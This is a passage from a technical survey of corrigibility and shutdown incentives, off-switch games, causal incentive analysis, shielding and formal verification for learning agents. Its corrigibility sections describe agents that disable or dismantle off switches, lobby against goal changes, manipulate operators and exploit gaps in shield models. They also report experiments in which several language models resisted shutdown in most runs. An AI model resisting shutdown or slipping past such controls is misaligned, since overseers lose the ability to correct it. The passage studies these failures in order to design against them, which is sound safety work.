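A trained predictor only approximates the ideal. To cover this case, Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the odds of a specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail still raises those odds by more than a set amount. They then sort predictors into bands by training loss, which measures the distance from the ideal. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. Then

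P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The proof applies the same bound to every band and adds the results. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once one assumes that C exists.

The conclusion therefore depends on the size of C and R, and the paper gives only plausibility arguments for both. R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C should be small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Sampling untrained networks would be a hopeless way to measure R, since almost none of them predicts as well as a trained one. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

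### Compensation for being switched off

The main question about agents has been whether people can switch them off or correct them. Nate Soares and others named this property in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent accepts being shut down or modified, does not manipulate its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures, and keeps these properties as it develops.

One approach, utility indifference, compensates the agent for exactly what it loses through shutdown. If a person switches the delivery robot off with probability p, the robot gets (1 − p)γ² by complying and γ³ by first disabling the switch. Suppose its designers add a reward worth γ² whenever somebody switches it off. Complying is then worth

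(1 − p)γ² + pγ² = γ² = 0.81

at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.729 for disabling the switch. The probability p cancels out, so the robot leaves the switch alone however likely a shutdown is.

The designers have to calculate the compensation precisely. If the compensation is even slightly too high and pressing the switch carries no penalty, the robot switches itself off. If p = 0.2 and the compensation is too low by more than 0.405, the robot disables the switch again.

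Even with exact compensation, the robot has no reason to keep the switch working, so it won't spend a step repairing the switch and will dismantle it if the parts are useful. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) lists failures of this kind that Soares and others raised in 2015. An agent might use the stop button for spare parts, build other agents without one, or fail to protect the button when somebody attacks, bribes or blackmails the agent.

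### Interrupted learners

A learning agent raises a further problem because interruptions become part of its experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

Suppose a person stops the robot halfway along the short corridor on one trip in five. The learning algorithm Sarsa updates its estimates from the action the agent actually takes next, including a forced stop. It learns that the short corridor is worth 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648. The long corridor is worth 0.656, so the robot switches to it and avoids the person. Q-learning instead updates from the best action available next, so its estimate for the short corridor stays at 0.81 and the robot keeps taking that route.

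Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa becomes so after a small change. The agent must still explore enough despite the interruptions, and the algorithm must record a forced stop as one of the agent's own actions. If it instead records that moving forward sometimes leads to a stop, Q-learning also arrives at 0.648.

### Indifference to new goals

Holtman extends compensation from shutdown to any change of goals. People can upload a new reward function through an input terminal, and the agent then receives a one-off correction:

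correction = V_old(s) − V_new(s)

This is the difference between the best values available in state s under the old and new functions. Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its present reward function will never change, provided that the terminal correctly records the previous setting. He also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future inputs. This second result also requires that the signal in the agent's computer affect the outside world only through the agent's actions.

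In a simulation, an agent runs a car factory and at first earns twice as much for a petrol car as for an electric one. After the sixth step, people upload a function that penalises petrol cars. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay this change. The agent never lobbied with the correction in place, but without it the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it prevented the change altogether.

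The correction worked less well in a second simulation, in which people would destroy the petrol machinery if the agent ignored the new function. The agent lobbied at intermediate levels of influence, although the theorem on indifference still held. The correction gives the agent what it would have gained by ignoring the change. Since ignoring the change would lead to an attack, the correction is smaller, and the agent benefits from delaying the change. An agent can therefore be indifferent to an input signal and still have a reason to manipulate the people who send it.

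Holtman calls another side effect "bureaucratic blindness". In one run, the agent spent its last step before the change on new petrol machinery that it never used. In another, it neglected the electric-car machinery, which broke down, and it could then build nothing worthwhile. A penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars solved the second problem, but designers have to think of each ability they want to preserve.

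Holtman also describes a learning agent that has the indifference property from the moment it is switched on. This is possible because the property concerns how the agent calculates values and requires no knowledge of the environment. For the same reason, the property does not protect the physical terminal, which the agent may still have an incentive to dismantle for parts.

### Thornley's theorems and a proposed remedy

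An agent can also be too willing to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design that gives the agent zero reward for being off and negative reward in every other state. An optimal agent then shuts down immediately if it can, which is fairly safe but not useful. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) therefore asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest this combination is difficult to achieve.

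*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem, which concerns an agent that can try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, is indifferent to swapping equally good outcomes, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about tampering only because of the results. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably causes it to be pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. This is because tampering only shifts probability between these two prospects, and the agent always prefers a shift towards the better one.

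According to *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will also give up more to manipulate the button. At a shutdown probability of 0.2, the delivery robot will spend two steps on disabling its switch if γ is 0.9, and 22 steps if γ is 0.99.

Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between trajectories of different lengths, while it still prefers better trajectories to worse ones of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to accept worse results at every length to make a long trajectory more likely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) imposes a related condition, that preferences about tasks and about shutdown must not depend on each other.

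Thorstad discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and others that trained agents in small grid worlds to behave in this way. They scored agents on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (coins collected at length l / most coins possible at length l)

P(l) is the probability that the run has length l. The agents achieved nearly the best possible scores on both.

Thorstad objects that neutrality can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run that yields one coin and a long run that yields 100. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, whereas an ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 100. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and others acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the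 ordinary sense. The neutral agent also extends its run half the time, so neutrality alone does not stop an agent from delaying shutdown.

Thorstad also questions whether we can learn much from the first theorem about agents that people have asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down might convince an agent that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences might object to tampering after such a request. The theorem still holds, because an agent that prefers to continue after the request will resist. But the theorem alone cannot show that resistance is likely, because that also depends on what the agent cares about.

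In the experiments Thorstad reviews, instructions could reduce models' resistance to shutdown, but the effect depended on the model and the wording. When Jeremy Schlatter and others interrupted models during a series of maths problems, OpenAI o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In another study, clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

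### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others used the idea that a shutdown decision carries information in the off-switch game of 2017. Suppose the delivery robot wants only what is best for its operator but is unsure whether a certain action is good. The action is worth +2 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. The operator knows which. The robot can act at once, switch itself off or let the operator decide:

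Act: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Deferring is best because the operator allows the action only when it is good. In general, if U is the value of the action, then

E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

The left side is the value of deferring to a perfect operator, who makes the best choice in each case, and the right side is the highest value the robot can get by making a single choice for all cases.

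Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 3 × e = 1.2 − 2.4e

The robot gains by deferring as long as the operator is wrong less than half the time. But if the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, it gains by deferring only if the operator is wrong even less often.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
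|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect operator, and if the operator ever makes mistakes, the robot does better by acting at once. A robot that is certain but wrong also acts without deferring. If the true probability that the action is good is 0.6 and the robot believes it is 1, the robot gets 0 on average, when deferring would have averaged 1.2. The incentive to defer thus comes from the robot's uncertainty about what the operator wants, and it usually weakens as the robot learns more.

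In games where neither side sees everything, giving the human operator more information, or the assistant less, can weaken the assistant's incentive to wait. Nayebi (2025) cites this result, by Andrew Garber and others, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

### Causal tests for incentives

These designs all try to remove an agent's gain from influencing something, and causal influence diagrams can help designers look for such gains. A diagram represents the agent's decision D, its utility U and other variables as points, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others defined an "instrumental control incentive" for diagrams with a single decision. Let o be what the agent observes. The agent has this incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some observation o and some alternative decision d for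 which

E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

On the left, X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision otherwise has its usual effects. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X affects its utility.

They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path of the form

D → … → X → … → U

Whatever the probabilities are, an agent has no incentive to control X unless a causal path runs from its decision through X to its utility. For the delivery robot, the path runs from the decision to disable the switch, through whether the switch works, to the reward for delivery. Designers can break this path by putting the switch beyond the robot's reach or by giving the robot an objective that does not depend on the switch.

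A path shows only that some choice of probabilities and utilities would create the incentive. Holtman found that one diagram fits both his corrected agent and the uncorrected agent that lobbies, because the diagram doesn't show that the correction cancels the agent's gain. The test can therefore give false alarms. It can also give false assurance if the diagram omits an arrow, for example because nobody realised that the robot could persuade the operator not to use the switch.

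Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed path-specific objectives in 2022, for cases where cutting a path in the world is impractical. Designers choose a "delicate" variable that the agent should not use as a means to its goal, and the agent maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through that variable. For the robot, the designers can calculate as if the probability of shutdown were 0.2 whatever the robot does to the switch. Complying is still worth 0.648, but disabling the switch is now worth 0.8 × 0.729 ≈ 0.583, because it takes an extra step and the calculation gives no credit for avoiding shutdown.

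To use a path-specific objective, designers need a correct causal model and must identify the delicate variables, which the agent should have no incentive to influence. A robot trained this way has no reason to protect its off switch. If its shortest route would damage the switch, the objective ignores the change in shutdown probability, so the proof doesn't cover the effect that the operator cares about. Path-specific objectives are best suited to variables that an agent is unlikely to disturb by accident.

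Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) applies such diagrams to shutdown. In their model, an AI system first makes a decision that can influence the human, the human responds, and the system then decides whether to obey. They distinguish this last decision from shutdown, which also requires any subagents to shut down.

As Nayebi summarises their result, three conditions together guarantee that the human does not lose on average: the system shuts down when told to, the human gives the order whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and immediate shutdown is not itself harmful on average. The second condition is demanding because people must notice in time that the system is doing harm.

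### Nayebi's corrigibility theorems

Nayebi tries to secure several of these properties in one design. In his one-step game, an assistant can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for approval. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

U₁ rewards waiting for approval, U₂ rewards preserving access to the switch, U₃ rewards telling the truth, and U₄ rewards avoiding irreversible changes. U₅ is the ordinary task reward. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with large enough gaps between some of them.

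Theorem 1 states that every optimal assistant waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth, avoids irreversible changes and otherwise pursues its task. The proof compares the most an assistant could gain by breaking a rule with what it would lose. For example, an assistant that acts without permission loses 2α₁ and can gain at most 2α₃ from the change in truthfulness, α₄ from reversibility and 2Bα₅ from the task, where B is the largest possible task utility. The weights make the loss larger than the possible gains combined.

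Obedience to a shutdown order is partly built into the game. If the assistant waits and the human chooses "off", the assistant shuts down automatically, so the theorem does not cover an assistant that waits for the answer and then ignores it. The assistant also cannot rewrite its own utilities in this game. Nayebi argues separately that no ordinary reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment where it can do so.

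Theorem 2 allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned utility, and let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the assistant falls short of the best policy. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is then at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

The Δs are safety margins that the designers set through the weights. For example, if the weights are 100, 50, 40, 20 and 1, task utility is at most 1, and the constant for irreversible acts has its most favourable value, then the margins are 98, 58 and 18, and C is about 0.083. Even with perfect planning, keeping the failure probability to at most 1 per cent requires ε_model to be below about 0.03, although deference alone can change the utility by 200.

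ε_model is the largest error over all possible histories. The paper's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which engineers can estimate from a test set, but a model with a small average error can still have a large error in a rare situation. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a designer would most want to show about a learned utility.

Theorem 3 extends the result to several rounds and to assistants that create other agents. Each new agent must inherit the same five utilities, because Nayebi also proves that no procedure can check every arbitrarily modified agent. The conditions are much stricter here. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by B. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, while the sum is more than 4α₄, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1 and γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for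 less than 1/81 of an immediate one, so the theorem does not cover agents that plan ahead like the delivery robot, which has γ = 0.9.

With the example weights, γ must be below about 0.041. The bound on failure also includes the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 0.04, the sum multiplies the errors by about 407,000 over five rounds, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

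Nayebi also models the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If no safety failure occurs, the probability that the meter exceeds λ at any point in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For ten rounds and λ = 0.5, this bound is about 0.99, so it provides almost no reassurance.

The bound in the last part of the theorem can guarantee that people benefit overall only if the lowest expected task utility in any safe situation is at least B. Since B is the highest possible task utility, every safe situation would have to be as good as possible, and the errors would have to be exactly zero. The one-step theorem gives a more useful bound. With the example weights and a failure probability of at most 1 per cent, the expected task utility is at least −0.01, provided that the human switches the assistant off whenever it would do harm and that switching it off is not harmful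 on average.

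## Checking a policy in a known model

If designers have a finite model of the environment, they can calculate what an agent's policy will do there, whatever the agent's goal. Compensation, deference and path-specific objectives instead try to change what the agent has reason to do. The standard method for calculating a policy's behavior is probabilistic model checking, and its best-known tools are PRISM and Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) divides the work into building a model, checking a property and extracting diagnostic information, such as the policy that produces the worst result.

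### From a model to a probability

Suppose the delivery robot makes three deliveries in a shift and returns each time by a route with nothing breakable. Nobody replaces a broken vase. The designers want the probability of a breakage during the shift to be at most 0.15.

The state has to record the robot's position, the condition of the vase and the number of deliveries left. Six positions, two conditions and three counts give at most 36 states. Designers usually write the rules as a short program rather than list the states by hand, and the tool follows every possible action from the initial state until it finds no new states.

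Next, they either fix the policy or leave the choices open and ask about all policies at once. In the second case, the query for the worst policy is

Pmax=? [ F broken ]

The tool then assigns each state s a number x(s), the highest probability of reaching a bad state from there. This number is 1 for bad states and 0 for states from which no bad state is reachable. For every other state,

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′)

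With a fixed policy, the maximum disappears and the equations are linear. For the robot, let x(k) be the worst-case probability with k deliveries left and the vase still whole. The long corridor adds no risk, so the worst choice is always the short one:

x(k) = 0.1 + 0.9 · x(k − 1), with x(0) = 0

This gives 0.1 for one delivery, 0.19 for two and 0.271 for three. The model as a whole therefore violates the limit of 0.15, and the tool can return the policy responsible, which takes the short corridor every time. The counterexample can be the set of runs under this policy in which the vase breaks on the first or second trip, since their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.09 add up to more than the limit. A policy that takes the short corridor only once breaks the vase with probability 0.1, which is within the limit.

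Even if the policy is a neural network, the verifier can run it in each state of a 36-state model and record its choices, without proving anything about the network's weights. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, checked a trained policy in a similar way. Their agent learned to cross a 6 × 6 grid while an adversary learned to collide with it. They turned the trained agent's behaviour into a Markov chain and used PRISM to calculate the probability that the agent reaches the goal. The chain's states record the agent's location but not the adversary's, which also affects what happens next, so an exact result for the chain is only an estimate for the game.

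Numerical error can also matter, because model checkers often solve the equations by successive approximation. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game in which players try to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. The highest probability of winning is 0.6314, but Storm returned 0.5815 when they relaxed its precision setting from 0.000001 to 0.1. If this were the probability of an accident, the less precise result would wrongly place the system under a limit of 0.6.

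### Large models and hidden states

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in a model. With 20 vases instead of one, the robot's model has up to 18 × 2²⁰ states, or about 19 million. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists running out of computing resources as one of the three possible results of a check.

A verifier can often avoid most of this growth. If the property is that no vase ever breaks, all states with at least one broken vase are equally bad, so merging them reduces the robot's model to 36 states again. In the board game, which has 22,469 states, merging states that behave identically removes 95 per cent of them. Storm can also store the game's 44,954 transitions as a decision diagram (a compressed graph) with 946 nodes. These savings depend on regularities in the model, and a model of a busy building may have few.

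Partial observability makes verification harder. An agent that cannot see the whole state must choose actions based on its history of observations, and there are infinitely many such policies. Volk and colleagues note that verification then becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case. Storm instead computes lower and upper bounds, which can be very close. In a version of the game where somebody secretly removes fruit before the start, the best policy wins with probability 0.6657 if the agent can see the trees and 0.6599 if it can't.

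To check that every policy stays within a safety limit, the verifier can assume that the agent sees the full state. Extra information only adds to the available policies, so the worst-case risk when the agent sees the full state is an upper bound on the worst-case risk when it sees only part of it. This assumption doesn't help a component that judges actions during operation, which needs to know the state itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses noisy sensor readings to estimate how likely each action is to be safe and shifts the policy towards the safer actions. This makes the policy safer but doesn't guarantee that it meets a safety limit.

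### Shielding a learner

The robot's model fails the check that covers all policies, as most useful models would, and a check on one policy no longer applies once the agent learns something new. A shield avoids both problems by blocking actions that could lead to a violation, so every policy the agent might learn is safe.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a temporal-logic specification and an over-approximation of the environment. They combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the agent chooses the next action. They then compute the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in this region.

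Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second, and up to one litre flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Six litres could therefore enter before the valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The resulting game has only 602 states. The shield can ignore how energy use depends on the water level, which the learner still has to discover.

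The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions in advance, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, the guarantee does not depend on the learning algorithm or the agent's goal, which is a major advantage over methods that require the goal to be defined. Even a robot whose goal was to break the vase could not do so through a shielded action. But the shield covers only the actions and effects in its model. If the model omits the off switch, the shield has no rule to stop the robot from disabling it.

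If the environment does something that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count their game as a win for the agent, since no strategy can be right for an environment that nobody described. The shield therefore guarantees nothing from that moment on.

In their experiments, an unshielded deep Q-network learning to drive a simulated car around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded version never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, which prevented all violations without changing the score. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four domains. The shields took at most a few seconds to compute, but people had to write the abstractions, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was exact.

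*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that crosses slippery ground beside lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that permits no risk would permanently ban the delivery robot from the short corridor. The designers' limit of 0.15 allows one trip through the corridor, but a shield can enforce this limit only if it keeps a record of earlier trips.

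*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a simpler method, the δ-shield, which blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a chosen factor. The robot's lowest achievable risk is zero, so the shield always blocks the short corridor, whose risk of 0.1 exceeds any multiple of zero. An additive version allows any increase up to a fixed amount. With a tolerance of 0.1, it allows all three short trips, for a total risk of 0.271. With a lower tolerance, it allows none, so neither version can be set to allow exactly one short trip.

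A shield with memory can treat the limit as a budget. If the robot starts with 0.15 and takes the short corridor, the budget b that remains when the vase survives has to satisfy

0.1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.15

so b is at most about 0.056. Another short trip has a risk of 0.1, and the shield blocks it. It could only let the robot randomise, with a probability of at most 0.56 of going short. If we value each delivery separately at γ = 0.9, one short and two long trips are worth about 2.12. Three short trips are worth 2.43, and three long ones 1.97.

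*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both guarantee that the limit is met and avoid interfering with every safe policy. For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss sends the robot to the east or west wing, each of which has one route that certainly breaks a vase and one that never does. A policy that breaks a vase in only one wing is safe, whichever wing it is, but a policy that breaks one in both is unsafe. The shield can detect which wing the robot is in, but not what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the vase-breaking route in both wings, it allows the unsafe policy, but if it blocks that route in either wing, it interferes with a safe one.

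Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by requiring the agent to report, before the coin toss, how it divides its risk budget between the possible outcomes, for example 1 for the east wing and 0 for the west. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the plan and then enforces it. Under some technical conditions, for every safe policy, this shield allows either that policy or one that is almost as good.

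Heck and colleagues keep the ordinary kind of shield and accept that it will block some safe policies. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's decisions. They add a decision to the allowed set only if the worst policy that this would permit still meets the limit. For a drone delivery task with a limit of 0.2 and an agent that ignored safety, they found the following:

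| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| No added risk | 0.000 | 21% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 0.054 | 24% |
| Built from logs, with memory | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built between runs, with memory | 0.160 | 54% |

The additive δ-shield had no effect here, and in a power-management task it allowed a risk of 0.479 when the limit was 0.01. The shields with memory met their limits and usually allowed more actions than the other safe shields. However, the table gives the share of actions allowed rather than the reward, so it does not show how many more parcels the drone delivered.

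The shield must also stay fixed during a run. In the example with two wings, a shield that updated itself immediately would allow the bad route in whichever wing the robot was in. The vase would break every time, even though each update would look safe on its own.

### Justified speculative control

Cars and robots move continuously, so their models have infinitely many states. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, replace the list of states with a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with differential equations. Their example is a car that follows another one and must not hit it. The car starts in a state that satisfies

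d ≥ v² / (2A)

where d is the gap, v is the relative speed, and A is the acceleration with which the car can open the gap. This leaves enough distance to avoid a collision by braking. The proof shows that if the controller takes only permitted actions, the gap never falls below zero, however often the car repeats its cycle of deciding and moving. It does not pick the best of these actions, which is the learner's job.

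KeYmaera X then derives two checks from the proved model. The controller monitor tests whether the proof permits an action. The model monitor tests whether the differential equations allow the latest movement. As long as the model monitor passes, the learner must choose a permitted action. If it fails, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may "speculate" by trying any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the agent visits during learning is safe.

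They compared this method with ordinary Q-learning by running each trained policy from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Environment | Method | Crashes | Loses the car in front | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Position errors in 5% of steps | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
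| Position errors in 5% of steps | Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The method eliminated crashes in the accurate model, as the theorem guarantees, but the car lost the car in front from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method reduced such cases, but their figures show a large increase. The specification does not require the car to keep up, so a car that always increases the gap satisfies it. The baseline is also weak, since Q-learning crashed almost as often after 100,000 steps as after 1,000.

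Speculation makes sense when the verified actions may be wrong, but it removes the guarantee just when something unexpected has happened. Fulton and Platzer tried rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that fit the model. When half of all steps had position errors, crashes fell from 41 to 34. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead presents a method that changes the equations, controller and proof together, so the agent can move to another verified model.

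*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same approach to highway driving. A monitor can hand control to a fallback controller when the network chooses an action that hasn't been proved safe, or a shield can restrict the network to proved actions during training and use. A verifier can also try to prove that the network never violates the monitor's conditions, which would make the monitor unnecessary.

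### When the model is learned

So far, the designers knew the probability that the vase breaks. Suppose they have to estimate it from 20 trials in the short corridor and see one breakage. The estimate is 0.05, which puts the risk of three short trips at 0.143, so a shield based on this estimate would allow all three. The true probability is 0.1, which makes the true risk 0.271. With that probability, there is a 39 per cent chance of seeing at most one breakage in 20 trials.

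Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the single estimate of each probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. They then build a shield that meets the limit for every set of probabilities inside these intervals. One breakage in 20 trials gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.001 to 0.249. The shield must meet the limit even at 0.249, so it blocks even one short trip taken with certainty. After 100 breakages in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from about 0.082 to 0.120, and the shield allows one short trip but not two.

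The shield guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence in the data, that the risk is at most 0.15. If the sample is among the misleading 5 per cent, the shield guarantees nothing. When a model has many unknown probabilities, the permitted 5 per cent must be divided among all of them, so each interval needs more data.

In experiments with media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, the interval-based shields met their safety limits. Shields based on point estimates often failed to meet them with few or moderate numbers of samples, though they frequently earned good rewards. The interval-based shields earned low rewards when data was scarce, and in one version of Pac-Man no shield could meet the limit until there were enough samples. With up to 20,000 samples per action, the interval-based shields earned rewards close to those of a shield that knew the true model. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes,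 so the theorem is much stronger evidence of safety than the test results. The method also samples every action in every state, including dangerous ones. This is reasonable in a simulator, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator.

Small uncertainties in a model's probabilities can lead to large uncertainty in the result. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die in their board game vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The highest probability of winning then lies anywhere between 0.43 and 0.80.

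Events that never occurred in the data may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designers know which transitions can happen or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, a few hundred uneventful trips through the long corridor rule out a hidden hazard there with 95 per cent confidence. A hazard with a probability of 0.001 would violate the assumption and could easily go unnoticed.

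For continuous systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. A shield switches to a backup policy when the learner's action might be unsafe, so only the backup needs verification, and it can be much simpler than the learned policy. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe throughout learning if the real dynamics are regular enough for the statistical model.

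The guarantees are weaker when the agent starts with less knowledge. *RECREG* (2026) develops versions of one shielding method for different levels of knowledge. If the transition probabilities are known, the shield guarantees safety from the first step of training. A model-free version estimates the risk of each action from experience. Its estimates provably converge, but this does not guarantee safety early in training, when they are still inaccurate. A version for deep reinforcement learning predicts the future with a learned neural world model, and its guarantee holds only if that model is correctly calibrated.

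## Proving properties of the neural network itself

If a policy only has to act in 36 states, a verifier can run the network in each of them and ignore its weights. This is impossible when the inputs are distances, speeds or camera images, because there are far too many of them. Neural network verification instead uses the weights to prove a statement about a whole region of inputs:

for every input x in region X, the output N(x) lies in set Y

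For example, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1 per cent in each pixel, and Y every output that labels the image a vase. Researchers call this property local robustness. X could also contain all distances to an obstacle below half a metre, and Y all speeds from which the delivery robot can still stop. The verifier usually looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

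### A network with two units

A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Consider a network with two such units and inputs x and y between 0 and 1:

N(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

At most one of the two terms is positive, so the output is the distance between x and y, which never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output is at most 1.5.

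Interval arithmetic replaces each quantity with its lowest and highest possible values. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two differences as independent when one is the negative of the other.

The verifier can recover this information by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≥ y, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x − y, which is at most 1. If x < y, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is y − x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all inputs, so the property holds. The verifier can also split the input region. If it halves the range of x, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.5 on each half. Also halving the range of y lowers the bound to 1.

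Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier computes a bound for each case and closes the case if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the case again. Each unit whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so n such units can lead to 2ⁿ cases. With 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, verifiers avoid most of these cases because one split often settles the signs of many other units.

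Better bounds also reduce the need to split. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, so

N(x, y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1

Here x and y cancel, so the verifier gets the exact maximum without any split. Zonotopes also preserve such relationships. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points Gε + c, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and each entry of ε varies independently between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same entry of ε vary together. In deeper networks these bounds are rarely exact and their errors accumulate from layer to layer, so leading verifiers combine them with branch and bound.

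### Hardness and the aircraft networks

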